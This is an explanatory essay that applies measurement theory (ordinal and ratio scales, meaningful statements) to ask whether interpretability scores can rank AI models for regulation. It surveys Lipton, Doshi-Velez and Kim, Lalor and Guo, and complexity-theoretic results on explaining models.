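# Is interpretability a measurable quantity that can rank AI models for safety decisions?

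## What measuring a property requires

Interpretability is the degree to which people, or tools working for them, can understand how an artificial intelligence (AI) model produces its behaviour. Understanding a modern model is difficult because nobody writes the rules it follows. A neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and image generators, is a long chain of arithmetic with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. An automatic training procedure changes the weights until the outputs are good. An engineer can print out every weight and still not know why the network gave one answer rather than another. Interpretability researchers try to explain why.

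Interpreting a network is slow work, partly because its obvious units do not correspond to human concepts. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) points out that single neurons, the small computing elements inside a network, often take part in several concepts at once, which makes it hard to write a complete dictionary of what each neuron means. One prominent remedy is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the first network's internal activity as a few active features, in the hope that each feature has one meaning.

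Researchers disagree about what "interpretability" covers. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) applies the word to understanding a model's internal structure and mechanism and how it reaches its predictions. Under this definition the values of constants do not matter, so Newton's law of gravitation is equally interpretable with the real gravitational constant and with the constant set to one. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines a narrower field, in which explanations must be about the network itself, refer to things really present in it, trace causes and be falsifiable. This definition excludes reading the reasoning that a chatbot writes out before answering, although the paper accepts that doing so may be useful in practice. A chatbot with clear written reasoning and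 opaque internals would score well on a measure of how understandable its reasoning is and badly on a measure of how understandable its internals are, so anyone who proposes a score has to say which kind of understanding it measures.

### Three uses for a score

A company or regulator choosing between two models might want the one that people understand better, so they would need to compare the models' interpretability. Billa (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, sees no way to compare interpretability directly across classes of model, and so compares it only within a class. A linear model counts as more interpretable if it has fewer non-zero coefficients, and a decision tree if it has fewer nodes. These counts don't show whether a linear model with twelve non-zero coefficients is easier to understand than a tree with twelve nodes.

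Merging several scores into one requires deciding how to weigh them against each other. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes four scores for the concepts that neurons respond to. Clarity is high when the examples that illustrate a neuron's concept resemble one another. Polysemanticity is high when the examples fall into groups with different meanings. Similarity compares the concepts of two neurons, and redundancy averages how closely each concept resembles its nearest match. A single figure for a whole network would depend on how much extra clarity is taken to make up for a given increase in redundancy.

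A score could also set a minimum: nobody may deploy a model that falls below a certain level.

Comparing models requires scores that put them in the right order. A weighted average requires scores that represent amounts, because it trades points on one property for points on another at a fixed rate. Setting a minimum score requires a point on the scale that corresponds to something outside it, such as inspectors' ability to catch a particular fault.

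### Objects, relations and numbers

Measurement theory studies what must be true of the world before numbers can do such jobs. Its most relevant branch here, the representational theory of measurement, grew out of a dispute about psychology that Luce and Suppes recount in *Representational Measurement Theory*. Norman Campbell, a physicist turned philosopher, argued that measurement requires a form of quantification that experiments can accept or reject. He held that the only known form was to combine objects physically in a way that behaves like addition, and psychology had no such operation. The psychologist S. S. Stevens replied by widening the definition of measurement to the assignment of numbers by any consistent rule. The representational theorists rejected Stevens's "any rule" and agreed with Campbell that measurement needs an experimental basis, but they denied that combining objects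 was the only one available. Interpretability is now in roughly the position psychology was in then, because it has many consistent rules for producing numbers but no agreement on what facts those numbers represent.

The theory starts from a set A of objects and a relation ≽ that someone can observe without using numbers. Let A be a handful of models, for instance, and let a ≽ b mean that readers who have studied both models predict the outputs of a on new inputs at least as well as the outputs of b. To measure is then to find a function f that gives every object a number, such that

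a ≽ b exactly when f(a) ≥ f(b).

The condition requires a's number to be at least as high as b's if and only if readers predict a at least as well as b.

Such numbers are easy to produce once an order exists. *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry* (Rizza, 2025) gives the example of a person who has ranked some items by preference without ties. The first item gets any positive number r. The second gets r + 1/2 if the person prefers it to the first, and r/2 if not. An item that falls between two others gets the average of their numbers. With r = 1, a second item that ranks above the first gets 1.5, and a third item between them gets 1.25. The 1.25 means that the third item ranks between the other two, but not that it lies halfway, because any number between 1 and 1.5 would have done as well.

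A model can fit the scores people assign and still fail to preserve their order. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) reaches this conclusion after comparing three versions of a neural network: a plain one, one with interpretability constraints added during training, and one with the constraints built into its layers. For example, if people scored three items 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and a network output 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, the average error would be only 0.13, but the order would be reversed.

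*Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963), an early survey of the approach, sets two problems for any measurement procedure. One is to justify assigning numbers at all. A representation theorem does this by proving that a suitable f exists if the relation obeys certain axioms. For a plain ranking of finitely many objects, the axioms are that every pair is comparable and that if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. These axioms are claims about the objects, so evidence can refute them. If they fail, no suitable f exists, even if a program outputs precise scores.

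The other problem is how far the assignment of numbers is unique. Someone else might have chosen a different function g from the same observations. A uniqueness theorem establishes how f and g must be related, and therefore which features of the numbers come from the objects and which from the choice of function. Without it, a ranking and a table of lengths look alike, since both are lists of numbers.

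### Minerals and rods

Mineralogists rank minerals by hardness with a scratch test, in which the harder of two minerals scratches the softer. The Mohs scale assigns numbers to this ranking, from 1 for talc to 10 for diamond. Since scratching shows only which mineral is harder, any other increasing series would have worked equally well, including one that put diamond at 11 or 4,000. It makes no sense to ask whether the step from 9 to 10 is bigger than the step from 3 to 4, because scratching doesn't measure how much harder one mineral is than another.

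Rods allow more. Two rods side by side show which is longer, and that gives an order. But a person can also lay rods end to end, and the combined rod is itself a rod to compare with others. Writing a ∘ b for the combination, the numbers now have a second fact to mirror:

f(a ∘ b) = f(a) + f(b).

Length can be measured by counting copies of a short rod laid end to end. If a long rod reaches past the 37th copy but not the 38th, it is between 37 and 38 short rods long. Shorter copies can narrow this range to any desired precision. Choosing a different short rod multiplies every length by the same constant, so the ratio between any two lengths stays the same.

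The procedure works because rods behave in particular ways, which Luce and Suppes set out as axioms. The total length does not depend on the order or grouping in which rods are joined. Joining the same rod to each of two others does not change how those two compare in length. A rod joined to a copy of itself is longer than the rod alone, and enough copies of any rod, however short, are longer than any other rod when joined together. A further axiom requires the set to contain small enough rods. Each axiom is an assumption about how rods behave, although the behavior is so familiar that it hardly looks like a discovery.

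Whether a measurement gives a ranking or an amount depends on the procedure and the facts it reveals, so neither hardness nor length is inherently tied to one kind of scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* mention other hardness tests that allow ratio scales, namely the Brinell, Vickers and Knoop tests.

It is hard to imagine an operation that would do for interpretability what laying rods end to end does for length. Someone could connect two models into one system, but that system may be much harder to understand than its parts because the parts affect each other, or hardly harder at all if the two are near copies. There is no evident reason why the difficulty should add up. Interpretability could still be a quantity, since later theory found ways to establish quantities without joining objects, such as conjoint measurement. But someone would have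 to show which other facts about models could provide the evidence that joining provides for rods.

### Scale types

An admissible transformation changes the numbers but preserves everything they were meant to represent. The set of admissible transformations defines the scale type. Stevens proposed the familiar classification of scale types, and Suppes and Zinnes stated it formally. Four types matter for interpretability.

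| Scale type | Admissible transformations | Example | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any strictly increasing function | Mohs hardness | order |
| Interval | f → αf + β, with α > 0 (new unit and zero) | temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit | ratios of differences |
| Ratio | f → αf, with α > 0 (new unit) | length, mass | ratios |
| Absolute | none | number of people in a room | the numbers themselves |

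Lower rows of the table allow fewer changes to the numbers, and the numbers carry more information. Each row needs a stronger set of facts to justify it than the row above.

Numbers alone don't determine their scale type. Suppes and Zinnes state that one has to know which observed relations the numbers represent and which numerical relations represent them. This is easy to miss with counts. Billa's number of non-zero coefficients is on an absolute scale as a count of coefficients, so a model with ten has exactly half as many as a model with twenty. As a measure of interpretability, the same number may be only ordinal. If we have grounds to believe only that fewer coefficients make a linear model easier to understand, we can rank the model with ten above the model with twenty, but we can't justify calling it "twice as interpretable".

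Suppes and Zinnes also complain that behavioural scientists often use instruments, such as mental tests and questionnaires, whose readings match no established measurement. A cook can trust a kitchen scale, by contrast, because someone has checked that the deflections of its pointer match a proper measurement of mass. Suppes and Zinnes do not call the unchecked instruments useless, since their popularity suggests otherwise. An interpretability metric that nobody has tied to an observed relation between models belongs in the same category. It may still help a researcher debug a network, but a regulator would need stronger support to rank companies' products by it.

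Rizza argues that the table's classification follows from modelling choices, such as treating a property as continuous, whereas some philosophers have taken it as a set of prohibitions imposed on scientists from outside. On this account, researchers are free to make different choices and get other scale types, but they cannot keep the assumptions and ignore the consequences. That seems the right attitude for a young field, where it is useful to ask what a score's users have assumed.

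### Meaningful statements

This gives a practical test for statements about scores. Suppes and Zinnes call a numerical statement meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible transformation of the numbers in it. Their examples use temperature, treating Celsius and Fahrenheit as equally good interval scales.

Suppose yesterday's highest temperature was 100 degrees Fahrenheit and today's was 110. The statement "today's maximum is 1.10 times yesterday's" is true in Fahrenheit. In Celsius, the same temperatures are 37.8 and 43.3 degrees, and their ratio is 1.15, so the statement is false. It is meaningless in the technical sense that its truth depends on an arbitrary choice of temperature scale.

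If the maximum temperatures on three days are 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit, the rises are 19 and 20 degrees, so the first rise was 0.95 times the second. In Celsius the maxima are about 15.6, 26.1 and 37.2, and the ratio of the rises is still 0.95. That statement about the ratio is therefore meaningful as well as true. A statement can also be meaningful but false, such as "the first rise was half the second."

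The same test applies to interpretability scores. Suppose a score is only ordinal, and one company's two models score 1 and 5 while another company's two score 2 and 3. The first company has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But an ordinal scale allows any relabelling that keeps the order, so we can replace 1, 2, 3 and 5 with 1, 4, 5 and 6. The averages are now 3.5 and 4.5, which puts the second company ahead even though no model has become easier or harder to understand. "This company's models are more interpretable on average" is therefore meaningless, whereas "the model with score 5 is more interpretable than the model with score 3" stays true under every such relabelling. On an interval scale, comparing the averages would also be meaningful, as Suppes and Zinnes show for average temperatures in two months.

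Under the definition, whether addition is acceptable depends on the whole statement in which it occurs. No arithmetic operation is banned outright, but some sums are meaningless even on a ratio scale. Suppes and Zinnes also allow that the condition may be necessary but not sufficient. A statement that passes the test does not depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers, but those numbers may still fail to measure interpretability.

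### Perrier's programme for AI

The most direct attempt to apply this theory to AI is Perrier's extended abstract *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (July 2025). Perrier argues that AI evaluation consists largely of incommensurable practices and proposes to rebuild it from the representational theory, the mathematics of probability, the science of physical measurement, and psychometrics (the methods psychologists use to infer hidden traits from test answers). Perrier lists interpretability with intelligence, capability, fairness, robustness and alignment, describes these attributes as at best partially overlapping or ill-defined, and says that the theoretical basis for combining or even ordering them "can be tenuous". Perrier adds that if a research group calls one system more interpretable than another based on an unvalidated metric, nobody can systematically compare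 the result across studies or over time. Validated measures could support licensing thresholds like the safety standards of other industries.

Perrier's abstract would require every claim of measurement to declare four items: the objects and their observed relations, the numerical system, the map from one to the other, and the transformations that leave the content unchanged. Perrier does not fill these in for interpretability, but the earlier example could supply them. The objects are some named models, with the relation "readers predict a at least as well as b". The numerical system is the real numbers with ≥. The map is whatever rule assigns the scores, and the admissible transformations are all strictly increasing functions until someone has evidence for a smaller set. A metric by itself supplies only the numbers and the map, but whether a comparison, an average or a minimum makes sense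 depends on the observed relations and the admissible transformations.

Perrier's programme is incomplete even for capability, its running example. Perrier leaves open whether one order can cover different tasks and how to rank two models when each beats the other on some tasks. For interpretability, Perrier proves no theorem and proposes no specific axioms. Perrier doubts that researchers will start from axioms for such an intangible construct, and expects them to collect data and fit statistical models of a hidden trait instead.

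Later work on AI evaluation applies measurement theory more loosely. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) checks whether benchmarks specify the real-world quantity behind their scores and whether differences between scores can be interpreted. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) places measurement on a spectrum from representational, as with length and mass, to pragmatic. A pragmatic measure is more like a price index, which people construct for a purpose and judge by how well it serves that purpose. Interpretability scores may well be closer to the pragmatic end. If so, their defenders would need evidence that the scores serve their purpose, and would not be justified in treating differences between scores as amounts of a property.

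### Theorems as a library

The representational theory has critics, including Joel Michell. Many object that it reduces measurement to representation and ignores error and the building of reliable instruments. Heilmann's *A New Interpretation of the Representational Theory of Measurement* (2015) avoids this dispute by treating the theory only as a library of theorems about when numbers can represent qualitative relations. The relations need not have been observed, and the objects may be idealised or hypothetical. The theorems then help researchers form a concept of the property, which is often the hardest part of measuring it.

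One task Heilmann has in mind is "backwards engineering", which means taking numbers already in use without a clear foundation and asking what relations between what objects would have to hold for the numbers to be justified. Economists, for example, applied a discount rate to future benefits for decades before anyone worked out an axiomatic basis for the practice. Similarly, given an interpretability metric such as a score for a sparse autoencoder, one can ask what comparison between models the score is supposed to represent, whether that comparison could satisfy the axioms for an order, and whether anything would make differences between scores meaningful.

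Rizza objects that describing measurement theory as a library of formal results for others to borrow gets the history backwards. On Rizza's account, measurement theorists worked on problems that arose in experiments, and their formal results, if anything, came from experimental work. The objection matters for interpretability because we could imagine a perfectly orderly relation of "easier to understand" and prove that numbers can represent it without learning anything about real models. Heilmann's own account leaves room for this, since it separates whether a concept can have a numerical representation from whether empirical relations support that representation. Answering the second question takes an experiment, which is unnecessary if the answer to the first is no.

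## What is being compared: models, methods or explanations

"Model A is more interpretable than model B" is neither true nor false until someone specifies a method, a reader and a question, just as "A is nearer than B" is neither true nor false until someone says nearer to what. Suppose an experimenter wants to test whether readers predict model A at least as well as model B. The experimenter must first choose the readers, set a time limit, and decide whether they will see the weights, a diagram or the output of an analysis tool. The experimenter must also choose the question, because predicting a model's next answer is a different task from explaining why it turned down one loan application. The comparison can come out differently depending on these choices.

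In *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020) kept the model fixed and varied part of the method. The model was a decision tree, a branching series of simple tests, that predicted which of 12 medieval copyists had written a sample from the Avila Bible. The tree was small enough for them to read off the true rule behind a decision. They then explained one decision with LIME, which imitates a complicated model near a single input with a simple linear formula. LIME's own measure of fit, on which 1 is a perfect imitation, averaged 0.13 when the ten handwriting measurements were unchanged, 0.39 when three of them were overwritten with a meaningless value, and 0.09 when the measurements were sorted into coarse ranges. Anyone using this fit as an interpretability score would have given the same tree three different scores, the highest of them for an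 explanation that was wrong about what counted for and against the decision.

Readers also differ in the explanations they prefer. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, suggest that experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know to a smaller, more opaque one, and that a hospital ethicist may have quite different preferences from a clinician. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) draws on philosophy and psychology to argue that a good answer to "why did the model do that?" is contrastive and selective. It explains why one thing happened rather than another and leaves out most of the causes. Two people with different alternatives in mind therefore need different explanations of the same output.

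### Lipton's senses of the word

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), the best-known attempt to sort out these meanings, separates transparency from post-hoc explanation. Transparency concerns how a model works, while a post-hoc explanation conveys something useful about a trained model without necessarily showing how it works.

Transparency comes in three forms. A model is *simulatable* if a person can take in all of it at once, or can work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Lipton notes that a model can meet the second condition but not the first. A balanced decision tree with 12 levels contains 4,095 tests, too many to keep in mind, yet each prediction uses only 12 of them. A model is *decomposable* if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Such meanings can be fragile. A linear model, which adds up weighted inputs,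 may link vaccination with a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether its inputs also include old age and immune deficiency. *Algorithmic transparency* is about training. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a unique solution, but Lipton knew of no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks.

Post-hoc explanations include written justifications, pictures that highlight the influential parts of an image, and lists of similar cases. People's explanations of their own decisions are also post-hoc, since nobody can report what their neurons did.

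Lipton argues that whether linear models are more interpretable than deep neural networks depends on the sense of interpretability. Linear models do seem more interpretable in the sense of algorithmic transparency. But they often need heavily engineered inputs to match a deep network's accuracy, whereas the network can take raw inputs that people recognise, so the network may be more decomposable. A linear model with thousands of inputs isn't simulatable. Deep networks also have an advantage for some post-hoc explanations, because they learn rich internal representations that researchers can visualise or use to find similar cases. Lipton therefore asks anyone who makes a claim about interpretability to fix a definition first.

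On Lipton's definitions, the senses of interpretability don form a single scale, because a model can be simulatable without being algorithmically transparent. A person could work through a neural network of five neurons by hand, and there might still be no guarantee about what its training procedure would produce on new data. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) comes close to treating the senses as a scale, since it counts every simulatable model as also decomposable and algorithmically transparent.

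### Three kinds of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim describe three kinds of evaluation. In *application-grounded* evaluation, real users do real work with a model's explanations, such as doctors making diagnoses, and experimenters compare how much those explanations help with how much human-written ones do. *Human-grounded* evaluation uses simpler tasks that lay people can do. Experimenters may ask them to pick the better of two explanations, predict a model's output, or say what change to an input would lead to a different output. *Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people and relies on a proxy, such as the depth of a decision tree.

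Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies most appropriate once someone has validated them, for example in experiments with people. They also doubt that proxies carry over from one kind of model to another. They ask how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes (typical examples that it matches new cases to), since one prototype can hold much more information than one feature.

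They propose collecting results in a large matrix, with a row for each real task, a column for each method, and in each cell how well the method served the task. One cell might record how much a shallow decision tree helped doctors identify pneumonia in patients under 30. This would be expensive, since every cell needs its own study. It would also make two of the hidden places visible, because each cell must name a task and a method. The matrix compares methods. Similarly, a score for a sparse autoencoder describes a tool that someone trained on a model, as well as the model itself.

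### Krishnan's objection and the replies

Some philosophers doubt that the concept of interpretability is worth repairing. Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that "interpretability" and related terms lack precise meanings when applied to algorithms. Without an adequate account of the concept, nobody can judge whether a technical feature such as sparsity defines it correctly. Pedeferri's 2021 summary of the paper highlights a related distinction between causes and justifications. When we ask someone why they gave an answer, we don't want to hear which of their neurons fired. Similarly, an account of how activity passed through an artificial network may not answer a request for reasons.

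Krishnan also argues that people often want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justification or non-discrimination. For example, a regulator who wants to know whether a bank's model discriminates by sex could change only the applicant's sex in many applications and compare the decisions. This would provide evidence without anyone understanding the model's internals. Krishnan thinks that people who treat a lack of interpretability as the problem overlook such options because they have already assumed one possible solution in describing the problem.

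Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, reply that there may well be other solutions, but this is no reason to stop defining the term. They separate explanation from understanding. If a conclusion follows from a law, it also follows from the twenty smaller laws that together imply that law. The longer argument is harder to follow but is just as much an explanation, so on their view a complex network is as explainable as a simple one and only harder to understand. They define interpretation as turning an explanation into a more understandable one, which makes explanations the primary objects of comparison. Calling one model more interpretable than another would then have to mean, roughly, that people can turn a full explanation of the first into an understandable one more easily or with less loss.

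Grote's view in *The Allure of Simplicity* is closer to Krishnan's. Grote considers opacity in medical machine learning a problem insofar as it may hinder two goals, ensuring that a model works beyond its training data and helping clinicians and machines make good decisions together.

Krishnan does not claim to have a decisive case for giving up interpretability and related concepts, and the charge of vagueness is much weaker once a claim specifies who is using the model, with what tools and for what task. "Junior radiologists who have used this tool for an hour predict A's output on these scans more often than B's" is precise enough to be tested and found false. Krishnan's argument about the ends interpretability serves is harder to answer, and it gives a regulator a reason to choose what to measure based on the decision at hand. If the worry is a hidden fault, for instance, it would be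 natural to measure whether auditors find it.

### Predicting the model

Doshi-Velez and Kim's prediction task would test whether readers predict model A's output at least as well as model B's. It compares models, each paired with the explanation that readers receive. A prediction counts as right if it matches the model's output, even when that output is wrong.

Lalor and Guo (2022), in *Measuring algorithmic interpretability*, list several user studies of this kind, including one by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues on how changes to a model affect people's ability to predict it. These studies directly observe something people can do, but they are costly, and Lalor and Guo complain that they do not show why one algorithm is easier than another.

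Readers' raw accuracy at predicting a model can be misleading. If a model approves 95% of loan applications, a reader who knows nothing about it and always answers "approve" will be right 95% of the time. A control group that sees no explanation would reveal this, but models could then be compared either by readers' final accuracy or by how much the explanation improved it. Suppose an explanation raises accuracy from 90% to 95% on model A and from 50% to 80% on model B. Readers predict A better, but the explanation improved their predictions of B more. The test inputs also matter, particularly for safety, because a reader could predict a model well on ordinary inputs but not on the rare ones that cause accidents.

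### Learning the model's rule

Lalor and Guo compare how much effort it takes to learn an algorithm. They pair each algorithm with a group of users, so the comparison explicitly accounts for who is learning it. Ideally, they would observe the effort users actually spend, but they use a calculation based on cognitive load theory instead. This theory of learning holds that people can keep only a few items in mind at once but can treat anything they have already mastered as a single item.

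They break the algorithm into steps that the group already knows. The load of a step *n* is

CL(n) = C(n) + P(n) + 1,

where C(n) counts the conditions to keep in mind during the step, P(n) counts the earlier steps that feed directly into it, and the 1 stands for the step itself. The cognitive complexity score adds up e^CL(n) over all steps, with e ≈ 2.718, and a higher score means a less interpretable algorithm.

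Users with little training see two steps in calculating the total revenue from a list of products: multiplying each price by its quantity (load 1) and adding up the results (load 2). The score is therefore e + e², or about 10.1. Users who know the dot product, which multiplies two lists item by item and adds up the results, see a single step with a score of e, or about 2.7. If the task includes only products priced above $10, every step gains a condition, and the scores rise to about 27.5 and 7.4.

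Lalor and Guo also scored two algorithms that predict how a user will rate a film. The first starts from the overall average rating and corrects it for the film and the user. It scored 172 for both the group with little training and the more expert group. The second averages the ratings of the most similar users, and it scored 360 for the group with little training and 259 for the more expert group. These results agree with the common view that the first algorithm is simpler, but agreement with common opinion on two algorithms is weak evidence that the score tracks how hard people find them.

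Lalor and Guo prove that no algorithm gets a higher score, meaning it takes more effort, for a group that knows more. But the order of two algorithms can differ between groups, as a calculation with their formula shows. Suppose one algorithm computes total revenue and another computes the total number of items sold at prices above $10. The second is one addition under one condition, and it scores e², about 7.4, for everybody who can add. It is easier than total revenue for users with little training (7.4 against 10.1) but harder for users who know the dot product (7.4 against 2.7). Each group therefore has a definite ranking of the two algorithms by effort, but no single ranking holds for both groups.

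The order also depends on the exponential function, which Lalor and Guo say others could replace with another nonlinear function. Three steps of load 2 score 22.2 in total, whereas one step of load 3 scores 20.1. With powers of 4 instead of e, the scores would be 48 and 64, which would reverse the order.

A more serious limitation for modern AI is that the formula counts steps and conditions but leaves out the values of the weights. Two neural networks with the same architecture would therefore get the same score, even if one had learned to detect tumours and the other to detect the hospital's watermark. The score measures how hard it is to learn the general procedure by which a network computes its output, rather than how hard it is to find out what a particular network has learned.

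### Computing an explanation

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) measure how much computation it takes to answer questions about a model, without involving human readers. They compare whole classes of models that turn *n* yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no output, and they prove each comparison mathematically.

A toy loan model illustrates the questions, called explainability queries. It gives 3 points for a steady income, 2 for savings and 1 for a long tenancy, and approves applicants with at least 4 points. An applicant who has all three scores 6 points, so the model approves the loan.

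- *Minimum change required*: can changing at most *k* inputs reverse the decision? Here one change is enough, because without the income the applicant has 3 points.
- *Minimum sufficient reason*: are there at most *k* inputs whose values guarantee the decision, whatever the others are? Income and savings guarantee approval. No single input does, so the smallest sufficient reason has two inputs.
- *Count completions*: if some inputs are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to approval? With the income fixed at "yes", three of the four combinations of savings and tenancy do.

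Anyone can check every case for a model with three binary inputs, but 50 inputs give about a quadrillion cases, so it matters whether there is a shortcut. Barceló and colleagues call one class of models strictly more interpretable than another with respect to a query if answering that query for the first class falls within a strictly easier category of computational problem. They applied this definition to linear models, multilayer neural networks and free binary decision diagrams, which generalise decision trees by allowing branches to rejoin, provided no path tests the same input twice.

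| Query | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check a given sufficient reason | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Count completions | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial time" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which theorists count as feasible. A "yes" answer to an NP-complete problem is quick to verify given a solution, but most computer scientists believe that no fast method finds one in every case. For coNP-complete problems, a counterexample makes a "no" answer quick to verify. Theorists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still, and that #P-complete problems, the counting counterpart of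 NP-complete ones, are at least as hard as any of the others.

Neural networks are harder than decision diagrams on every query, and harder than linear models on every query except counting, where the two are in the same complexity class. This matches the usual opinion. Which of the other two is easier depends on the query. To find a smallest sufficient reason in a linear model, a program can rank the inputs by how strongly they support the decision and add them in that order until they guarantee it. No such shortcut is known for diagrams, and the problem is NP-complete even for decision trees. Counting is easier for diagrams, because a program can work backwards from the end points, combining the counts from the two branches at each test. For a linear model, it has to count how many combinations of weights stay under a limit, a version of the knapsack problem that is #P-complete.

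Even that reversal depends on whether the count must be exact. Barceló and colleagues show that, for linear models, a program can closely approximate the count in polynomial time, and can find the exact count quickly if the weights are small whole numbers. Under standard assumptions, neither shortcut works for neural networks. Someone who needs only an approximate count therefore has less reason to rank diagrams above linear models.

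Using a finer classification of hard problems, the same paper shows that networks with 6 layers are strictly more interpretable than networks with 36 layers on minimum change. The result requires weights with few digits, and it assumes, as theorists do, that certain complexity classes are distinct. The theorem does not establish a difference between networks with 6 layers and networks with 12.

Later papers vary the queries. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) asks how much of an input can change while the decision stays the same, and again finds linear models and decision diagrams easier than neural networks. *Hard to Explain* (2024) studies the same three kinds of model but considers only inputs that resemble the data a model is meant for, whereas a sufficient reason as originally defined must hold even for input combinations that never occur.

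These are the firmest comparisons of interpretability available, because they are theorems. But they apply to the worst case in a class, so they do not rank two particular networks that a company has trained. They also do not show that a person would understand the answers. A program might take only a second to find a smallest sufficient reason that contains 400 inputs. Barceló and colleagues present their work as a study of how far a formal notion agrees with folk wisdom, and acknowledge that the ranking depends on the queries chosen.

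### Comparing only within a class

Billa's comparison of 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets is more cautious. It labels each method with the sense of Lipton's that fits it best: decision trees with simulatability, linear models with decomposability, and nearest-neighbour methods, which copy the answers from similar past cases, with algorithmic transparency. If the labels are right, a tree and a linear model are interpretable in different senses, which is a good reason not to put them in one ranking.

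Billa compares models within the same class by counting their parts. Lasso, a form of linear regression that pushes unhelpful coefficients to zero, left fewer non-zero coefficients than ordinary linear regression and predicted about equally well. Among decision trees, a method that searches for the best small tree produced trees with far fewer nodes than the standard method did. These trees were only slightly less accurate but took roughly a hundred times as long to train.

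This comparison is between individual trained models, and it is easy to settle because anyone can check the count. It is a comparison of interpretability only if fewer parts make a model easier to understand. That assumption is plausible for two trees built from the same kind of test, but doubtful even for polynomial regression, which Billa includes with the linear models. Polynomial regression has terms such as the square of age or age times income. Billa concedes that these are harder to understand than ordinary terms, but counting gives every term the same weight.

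### Three ways to remove the hidden places

The score s(a; m, r, q) measures how well readers *r* answer question *q* about model *a* using method *m*. A regulator who wants to say "a is more interpretable than b" without qualification needs some way to remove the score's dependence on *m*, *r* and *q*.

The simplest way to make models comparable is for a standard to fix the tool, the inspectors' training, the hours they get and the questions they must answer. Each model then has one success rate, which can be compared with any other model's. Lipton asks for this kind of specification, and Krishnan's argument about ends suggests how to choose the questions. However, the result holds only for the conditions tested, and a developer could build a model to suit the chosen tool without making it easier to understand by any other means.

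Another way is to require agreement, so that *a* ranks at least as high as *b* only if s(a; m, r, q) ≥ s(b; m, r, q) for every method, reader and question under consideration. This relation is transitive, because if *a* is never worse than *b* and *b* is never worse than *c*, then *a* is never worse than *c*. But it can leave pairs unranked. On Barceló and colleagues' four queries, decision diagrams and linear models both rank above neural networks, but neither ranks above the other. The two revenue tasks are also unranked if both groups of users count. Adding readers or questions can never rank an unranked pair, so the more of them a regulator includes, the fewer pairs it is likely to be able to rank.

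Agreement across methods is also difficult because many methods apply to only one of the models. An inspector can read a small decision tree's rules directly, but a large neural network has no such rules. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez think it is impossible to define metrics that cover all the leading methods, because some assign weights to features and others present examples.

The remaining option is to credit each model with the best possible method:

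I(a; r, q) = the highest value of s(a; m, r, q) over all methods *m*.

Examining each model with the best tool available for it comes closest to treating interpretability as a property of the model, because a poor tool doesn't lower a model's score. Evaluators still have to fix the reader, the question and a time limit. Without a time limit, a patient enough reader could calculate any network's output from its weights by hand, and every model would score 100%.

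Nobody can try all methods. If readers predict A correctly 70% of the time with the best tool so far and B 60% of the time, the true values are at least 70% and 60%, and somebody may yet invent a tool that raises B to 90%. Two lower bounds don't establish an order, however far apart they are. To show that A is ahead, a researcher would need an upper bound for B, an argument that no method could do better than some figure. Hardness proofs like those of Barceló and colleagues are arguments of this form. If the usual assumptions hold, they rule out any fast method that works for every network in a class, but a fast method may still exist for the particular network under inspection.

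A regulator who has to decide this year might reasonably use the best tool now available. That again fixes the method, and a new tool could reverse the ranking even if neither model's weights changed.

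## Whether models can be put in order

Suppose a standard fixes the tool, the readers and the question. Inspectors can then compare any two models, a and b, and record whether readers understand a at least as well as b, written a ≽ b. A single score can replace these comparisons only if they satisfy the two axioms for a ranking, *completeness* (a ≽ b or b ≽ a for any two models) and *transitivity* (if a ≽ b and b ≽ c, then a ≽ c). A relation that satisfies both is a weak order, called "weak" because it allows ties (both a ≽ b and b ≽ a).

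### Counting as a score

For a finite set of models, the score f(a) can be the number of models in the set that a is at least as interpretable as, including a itself. If A ranks first, B and C tie for second, and D ranks last, then A scores 4, B and C score 3 each, and D scores 1.

To see that counting always works, take two models with a ≽ b. Any model x with b ≽ x also has a ≽ x, by transitivity. So a's count includes every model in b's count, and f(a) ≥ f(b).

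Now suppose a ≽ b is false. Completeness then gives b ≽ a, so b's count includes everything in a's count. It also includes b, which a's count does not, so f(b) > f(a). Combining the two cases, we get a ≽ b exactly when f(a) ≥ f(b).

Another function g may represent the same comparisons as f. If f gives two models the same number, each is at least as interpretable as the other, so g must also give them equal numbers. If f puts a strictly above b, g must too. Hence g is a strictly increasing transformation of f, and any such transformation represents the comparisons equally well. The scale is therefore ordinal, and the scores 4, 3, 3 and 1 could be replaced by 90, 12, 12 and −5.

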